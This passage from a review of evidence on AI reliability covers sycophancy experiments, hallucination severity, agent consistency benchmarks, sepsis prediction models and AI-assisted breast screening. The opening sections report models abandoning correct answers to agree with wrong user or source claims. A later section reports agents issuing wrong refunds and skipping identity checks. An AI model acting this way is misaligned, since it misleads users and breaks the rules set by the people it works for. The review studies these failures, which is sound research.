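More recent experiments have tested whether a user's opinion changes a model's answer to a factual question. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models with downloadable weights about 42,000 questions, each with a single short answer that required no calculation. They asked the questions alone, with a correct opinion added, and with an incorrect one. Every model did best with a correct opinion and worst with an incorrect one.

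The drop in accuracy depended on how the opinion was worded. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. The largest drop, from 57% to 28%, came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" But a model that replies "X" has arguably answered that question correctly, and the same literal reading would earn a point on KaBLE, so the 29-point drop probably overstates how easily the models were misled. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or put pressure on the model made little difference. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions, but no better at correcting their own mistakes.

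Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four more powerful models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. To multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, they added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models often switched to that option, and did so more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the one the source supported.

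In some cases, the researchers also told the models that only an independent examiner, not the user, would see the answer. If the models were trying to please the user, this should have made them less deferential, but it made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely a side effect of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. The models give a user's unsupported opinion too much weight as evidence.

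If that is right, making a model less deferential could also make it worse at accepting corrections. In another test, half the suggestions were wrong and half would have corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore less likely than Sonnet 5 to be misled, but also less likely to accept a correction.

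These percentages are not error rates, because on this set of questions a model that adopted every suggestion would get half of them right, and so would a model that ignored every suggestion. A model can beat 50% only by distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. Outside the laboratory, the better policy depends on how often users are right when they disagree with the model. A model that rarely changes its answer suits users who know little about the subject, while a specialist who spots a mistake needs one that changes its answer when corrected.

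Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in two small open models. Each model has several billion weights, the numbers that determine its output. The researchers set the 1,000 weights that contributed most to agreement with mistaken users to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same weights cause flattery about a user's work or conduct, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

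Models in these experiments were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer when it appeared to come from a lookup tool, so a web search that finds a mistaken page could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A user who wants an independent opinion can avoid part of this problem by asking the question before suggesting an answer.

### Trivial and serious errors

None of the rates so far account for how much harm each error would do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, the orthodontists Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five language models without web access. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a clinical procedure that doesn't exist.

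Most of the difference came from references. A response counted as hallucinated if the researchers' software could not verify at least one of its citations, and in 78 responses the only fault was a failed request to a bibliographic database. Excluding these reduced the overall rate to 74.2%. An untraceable reference wastes a reader's time and makes the advice hard to check, but the advice itself may be sound. The software also flagged 53 responses for unsupported numbers, but the researchers reviewed these and judged only 9 to contain an incorrect figure.

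The choice of measure also changed how the models compared. The share of responses with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. Llama cited nearly 11 sources per response and Claude only three, so Llama had more chances to get one wrong. For errors that could affect treatment, the range was only 10% to 16%, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish any two models. The models may still differ in safety, because 100 questions are too few to consistently detect a difference of six percentage points.

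Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included something that does not exist, such as an invented brand of brace, in 45 of the questions. Serious errors occurred in 26.7% of the responses to these questions and 1.8% of the responses to the others. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, under which only responses to questions with an invented element could be scored as a "fabricated procedure". Still, the figures suggest that a mistaken assumption in the question is an important source of risk.

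Allaf and Ozcan used their own judgment to decide which errors were serious. Under several other definitions they tried, the overall hallucination rate was still 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of serious errors. The models they tested were not the newest, but the point about measurement doesn't depend on that. The earlier rule for deciding when checking is worthwhile depends partly on the harm an error causes, which a hallucination rate alone doesn't measure.

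### Whether agents succeed twice

An agent can send a payment or delete a file, so its errors can do harm before anyone reads its output. Pan and colleagues argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system is capable of, not how reliable it is. The most thorough attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their average accuracy is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

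The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent works in customer service for an airline, where it talks to simulated customers and changes bookings or issues refunds according to the company's rules. The researchers measured four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, by running every task five times under identical conditions
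- robustness, by rewording the instructions in five ways, changing the format of the data, and making software tools fail with a probability of 20%
- predictability, by asking the agent after each task how confident it was of having succeeded
- safety, by having a language model check for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

Their measure of outcome consistency uses *p*, the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes in five give a *p* of 0.8 and a score of 0.6², or 0.36, while three successes give a score of 0.04.

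Two agents with the same accuracy of 80% can score differently on this measure. An agent that always completes the same 80% of the tasks and never the others scores 1, while one that completes each task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores run slightly high, because with only five runs an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero.

Over the two years of releases in the study, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer service tasks in τ-bench may be more structured, which makes it easier for agents to behave the same way each time, but they note that other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the gap.

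Calibration improved clearly and was particularly good in the Claude models. Models also followed rules better, and each company's most capable models broke the fewest. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an occasional disaster.

Consistency hardly improved. Agents that could complete a task often failed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models may have more ways to approach a task, which makes their behaviour more variable. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely between runs of the same task, which makes costs hard to budget.

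Agents also made little progress on GAIA in telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent models were worse at it than earlier ones. They generally improved on τ-bench. A well-calibrated agent can still be unable to tell its successes from its failures, like the system in the earlier example that gave every patient the same risk. This may be the most important weakness the study found for an organisation that can review only some of an agent's work.

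In tests of robustness, most models coped well when a tool failed or the data arrived in a different format, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. Customers phrase requests differently, so an agent that passes a test with one standard wording may do less well with the public.

### The limits of the agent tests

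Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The four aspects of reliability and the formulas for combining them are also partly matters of judgement. For example, a company that wants an agent to produce varied ideas has no reason to value consistency.

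The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Developers sometimes leave some randomness in because it can improve accuracy, so agents in use may be less consistent than those in the study. All 15 models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Because scores on AA-Omniscience rose so much in a single year, the findings are better evidence about the trend up to mid-2026 than about the best agents available at the end of 2026.

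Benchmarks contain errors. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench were faulty. Some were marked against a wrong answer, and others were ambiguous. If correct solutions to all 24 had been marked wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 sound tasks for their main results and compared them with results for the full set. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. Calibration improved too, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty marking doesn't account for the study's main finding. But with only 26 tasks, a single task changes an agent's accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

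Faults like these matter more as models get better. Suppose 3 in every 100 questions on a test such as AA-Omniscience had a wrong official answer, and a model answered all three correctly. If the model had 31 apparent errors in 100 questions, like Claude 4.1 Opus, the wrong official answers would account for about a tenth of them. If it had 12, like Claude Fable 5.2, they would account for a quarter. When a model's score approaches 100%, somebody needs to check the remaining apparent errors by hand before concluding anything from them.

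### Whether capability will bring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues favor measuring reliability separately rather than assuming that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant in practice because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect agents to remain imperfect on such tasks because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

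The objection is somewhat stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. The average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)².

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

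An agent with 60% accuracy can be almost completely erratic, but one with 95% accuracy has to be fairly consistent. On any fixed set of tasks, then, more capable agents are more consistent once accuracy is high enough. People who use better agents for the same work as before should find the agents more dependable. But if people give agents harder work after each improvement, accuracy may stay too low to guarantee consistency.

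High accuracy does not guarantee other aspects of reliability. An agent that completes 99% of tasks with the standard wording could still do much worse when a customer phrases the request differently. It could also be unable to identify the 1% of tasks it had failed. Its owner would then have to check everything or accept the failures, and accepting them might be fine for drafting emails but not for transferring money.

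Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before allowing an agent to work unsupervised, much as aircraft systems must pass certification. The evidence on human review is a reason for caution even when a person approves the work, because reviewers offer protection only if they notice the failures, and people often accept fluent wrong answers.

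## Predictive systems checked where they are used

Laboratory tests measure how a system performs on tasks researchers have chosen. Once a predictive system is in use, researchers can also compare its predictions with what later happened to the people concerned. Hospitals are a good place to do this because they record both the predictions and the outcomes. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It is perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in healthcare, and several teams have checked it independently.

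### The first version

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and a warning could have helped them most.

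Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of American health agencies, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher on the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

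A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. Its AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The likely reason, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, is that the model calculates its score from a record that includes the tests and treatments doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The model could therefore look accurate because its scores reflected what doctors already suspected.

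### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different type of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays, including short emergency visits, in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

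| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Michigan's positive predictive value can be calculated from the other figures. Of every 10,000 stays there, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of these, or 246. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590 stays, or about 1,630. So 246 of 1,876 flags are correct, which is 13%. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags are correct than Oregon's because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital can't just copy another's threshold, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory (last row).

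Michigan's 4.1% leaves out three in ten of its sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. If they had counted these patients as missed, the model's sensitivity would have been about 42% instead of 60%. The model could hardly have given early warning of sepsis in people who arrived with it, but a hospital manager who reads "60%" might not realise that the figure excludes them.

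On the same stays, the new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range Wong and colleagues found. The AUROC also stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so the new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

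Staff were already receiving the new model's alerts, which is a possible source of error. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have caused a patient to be counted. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and staff had previously received alerts from the old version.

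### Counting by stay or by prediction

The model produces dozens of scores during a typical admission, and its apparent accuracy depends on how researchers combine them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version both by stay and by prediction, using the same 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 by stay but 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

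In the first analysis, each hospital stay counts once. The researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. In the second analysis, they looked at the model's recent scores every hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for the four days before sepsis begins. The first analysis counts this as one correct alert, while the second counts it as 96 hourly predictions, of which only the last eight are correct.

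Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. This method ignores false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later became septic. Patients with sepsis also typically stayed nearly a week, while half of those without it left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

Which of the two counts to use depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch closely can reasonably count by stay. A nurse deciding whether to interrupt other work for an alert needs to know how often an alert at that moment is correct. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

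Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, which then mutes the alerts closer to onset. A model's usefulness could therefore depend on a setting that doesn't affect how it calculates risk.

### Which definition, and which patients

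In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version against three of doctors' definitions of sepsis. They used 198,494 stays in Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Staff did not see the scores. The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

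| Definition | Main use | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

All three rows use the same patients and scores. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but had a higher AUROC for SEP-1. Its flags were less reliable for SEP-1, though, largely because fewer than half as many patients met that definition. A supplier could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same product, depending on the definition used.

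The mix of patients matters at least as much. About two-thirds of the stays were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Predictions were also best in the emergency department, worse on ordinary wards, and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

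The same pattern appears in hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the old version that covered more than 800,000 stays in nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where early warnings might seem most valuable.

Local tuning may account for some of the new version's improvement, but these studies can't show how much. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned the model, and Mass General Brigham had trained it on about 250,000 of its own hospital stays. The Tufts hospitals used it untuned and got an AUROC by stay of 0.86, well within the range of the others. For individual predictions over eight hours, the AUROC was much higher at Mass General Brigham (0.84) than at Tufts (0.62). Tuning may not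 explain that gap, because the patients were different and Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, which may be a harder test. Running the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients would show how much tuning helps.

### Other medical predictions

Epic sells several other predictive tools. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 22 external validations. The table lists the five tools for which they could calculate an average.

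| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in external validations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (old version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, though only slightly for deterioration and readmission. Performance also varied widely between sites. The deterioration tool's AUROC ranged from 0.63 in a study of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 for surgical patients at one hospital. Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation in each tool's results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages would be lower still.

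Most models are never tested this way. *When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) cites a review of 572 studies of prediction in intensive care, of which only 84 tested a model on data from other hospitals. Azam and Singh's own model estimated patients' blood pressure from other measurements. They judged it by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value is worse than that. For systolic pressure, the model's R² was 0.248 on the records used to develop it and −0.024 on records from other hospitals. Adjusting the predictions afterwards barely helped. The external sample was small, at 1,060 patients, but the result shows that a model can lose all its predictive value at other hospitals.

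A fall in positive predictive value is harder to interpret. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an American health survey that included blood tests. The model identified people with diabetes from eight facts, such as age, weight and smoking. When they tested it on nearly 1.3 million people from a telephone survey, the AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 and the reported positive predictive value fell from 43.8% to 22.3%.

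Those two percentages don't quite fit the paper's other figures. In the first survey, 18.5% of people had diabetes, and the model's sensitivity was 76.2% and its specificity 69.5%, which gives a positive predictive value of about 36%. In the telephone survey, 13.3% had diabetes, sensitivity was 68.7% and specificity was 67.2%, which gives about 24%. The fall is then 12 percentage points instead of 21. Lowering the base rate alone would reduce the value from 36% to 28%, so most of the fall comes from diabetes being less common in the telephone survey rather than from the model getting worse at recognising it.

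The telephone survey also relied on people to report their own diagnoses. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes would count as healthy, so a correct flag for that person would count as a false alarm. Nobody was using this model in clinics, so the comparison shows what can happen when the population and the measurements change, not how a working product performed.

### Different patients or a faulty model

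A model can be sound even if its external performance drops, though such a drop is often taken as evidence that it is unsound. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They predicted which patients would die within 30 days of having a heart valve replaced through a catheter, using data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site.

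At four of the five hospitals, the model made larger errors than it had on new patients from the hospitals where it was trained. The researchers then gave more weight to patients at each test hospital who resembled the training patients. At three of the four hospitals, the difference in error shrank or disappeared, which suggests that the model had learned sound relationships but the patients were unlike those it was trained on. At the fourth, a clear difference remained, so something other than the recorded differences between patients must have caused it.

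This distinction matters most to the hospitals that supplied the training data, since they can keep using a model if it failed elsewhere only because the patients there were different. It is less reassuring for the new hospital, which still has to treat those patients. At all five sites, errors were markedly larger for patients unlike those in the training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that a new hospital with few such patients could use the model but withhold its predictions for them, which is a form of abstention, while one with many should adapt the model first.

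### Predicting how lives turn out

Sepsis develops within hours or days, and the model receives new measurements until it does, but predictions about education, work or family have to be made years ahead. The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition held in 2017 whose results appeared in 2020. It used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15.

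Contestants received thousands of facts about each family up to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household was short of money for basic needs. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the organisers released the outcomes for 2,121 families, used another 530 to give contestants feedback, and withheld 1,591 for the final test so that nobody could do well by fitting a model to the test cases.

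*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that teams submitted 160 models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning, and that all of them predicted poorly. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a best R² of around 0.2 for several of the outcomes, which means that squared errors were 20% smaller than those from predicting the average outcome for everyone. The typical error was only about 11% smaller, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The best models did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

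The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility on 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

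Even where predictions succeeded, machine learning added little. The researchers compared each chosen model with a formula that used only the single most informative fact. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain for height was about 0.3, but a formula with just one more fact, using a child's sex and relative height at age 9, predicted height at 15 almost as well as the best of thousands of models. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientists' careers. The h-index, a common measure of how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers, builds up over a career, so a forecast can look impressive while doing little more than carrying the past forward.

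A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially when the outcome is rare. Michigan's sepsis flag has an R² of only about 0.05, yet 13% of the patients it flags have sepsis, about three times the 4.1% rate in the whole population. Some of the 484 outcomes may be predictable in the same limited sense. But this doesn't affect the comparison with the one-fact formula, which does more to weaken the case for complex models.

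### Data, method or chance

Hardt and Recht raise the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over the six years between the contestants' last information and the outcomes. Or the models may have been too crude, or the data too limited or of the wrong kind. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested these explanations under much better conditions. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

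The contestants first used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Some teams then used government records on the whole target population of nearly six million people, with information on income, education, housing and family going back to 1995. The organisers scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. A perfect score is 1.

| | Survey | Government records |
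|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Sensitivity of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The choice of method does not seem to have been the main limit on performance. The best models in both parts combined many decision trees, a well-established technique. A language model trained on life histories written as text and a neural network designed for sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the government records. Combining the best models did not help either. The five leading models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. But Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods, so a better one may still exist.

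The kind of information limited accuracy more than the number of people did. With the government records, accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases. A formula based only on whether people said they intended to have a child, and when, scored 0.64 on the survey, and most of the contestants' models failed to beat it. The government records don't include these intentions. The F1 scores of the survey and records models aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But after adjustment for this, the survey model still scored 0.63 or above, and it also made smaller errors when the researchers tested both models on the same people. Adding the records-based predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available, so the records held some information that the survey lacked.

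Sivak and colleagues estimated how much was due to chance by simulating a population in which only age, partnership and intentions affected whether people tried for a child, and everyone acted on their intentions. Chance still determined how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about everyone scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's. The range is wide because nobody knows how many unplanned births result from failed contraception.

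Chance in reproduction alone rules out perfect prediction, but it does not explain why the best survey model did no better than 0.76. Some of the remaining gap may come from missing information, such as health records, which the contestants were not allowed to use. The rest may come from kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a new partner. We can't tell from the competition how much each contributes, and the balance could be different for grades or income, where a ceiling can't be calculated from the biology of conception.

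## Trials and outcome studies that compare machines with people

A model that often makes mistakes may still make fewer than the people who would otherwise do its job. To find out, researchers need to compare outcomes when people and machines handle the same or similar cases. Psychologists ran such studies long before modern AI existed.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions included which patients would respond to treatment, which students would get good grades and which prisoners would violate parole. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

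*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of combining information about a person, such as test results, life history and interviewers' ratings. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information informally and may discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. The equation can include an interviewer's impression, scored as a number, so the interviewer may have contributed useful information even when the equation predicts better than the expert.

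*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, neither had a clear advantage. When the two are about equally accurate, a formula that costs less than the expert still has an advantage.

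A formula can predict better than an expert simply by being more consistent. Suppose an expert has a sound rule for weighing the evidence, and predictions that followed it exactly would have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. The expert applies the rule unevenly, however, because of tiredness, mood or the previous case. If the expert's judgements of the same files on two occasions have a correlation of only 0.64, the judgements' correlation with the outcome falls to 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. The share of the variation in the outcome that they account for (R²) drops from 25% to 16%. A formula that applied the expert's rule exactly would bring it back to 25% without using any extra information.

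In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their answers to a personality questionnaire. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

Meehl also described the main exception, which is when a person knows a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. A formula might correctly predict every week that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will make a better prediction. However, experts think they have found such exceptions too often. If they overruled formulas only when they had good reason to, they would have won more of these comparisons.

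Most of this evidence concerns short formulas, often just weighted sums, that predict a defined outcome from a few measurements. It supports using a fixed rule for that kind of task, but it has little bearing on language models, which can answer the same question differently on different runs and so may lack the consistency that gave formulas their advantage over people.

### Radiologists with and without AI

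Medicine has since produced large randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps. In the largest breast screening trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. They reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

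In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because radiologists still read every mammogram in this group, the trial did not test the software by itself.

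| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

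The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These are often aggressive, and they are the most direct sign that screening has missed something. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. It therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

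The gain in sensitivity was significant, but extra detections can raise sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have put roughly the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

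Finding a dangerous tumour two years earlier could save a life, but some tumours would never have caused trouble, and finding those leads only to needless treatment. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' results support this view, since they found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. However, the trial did not compare deaths.

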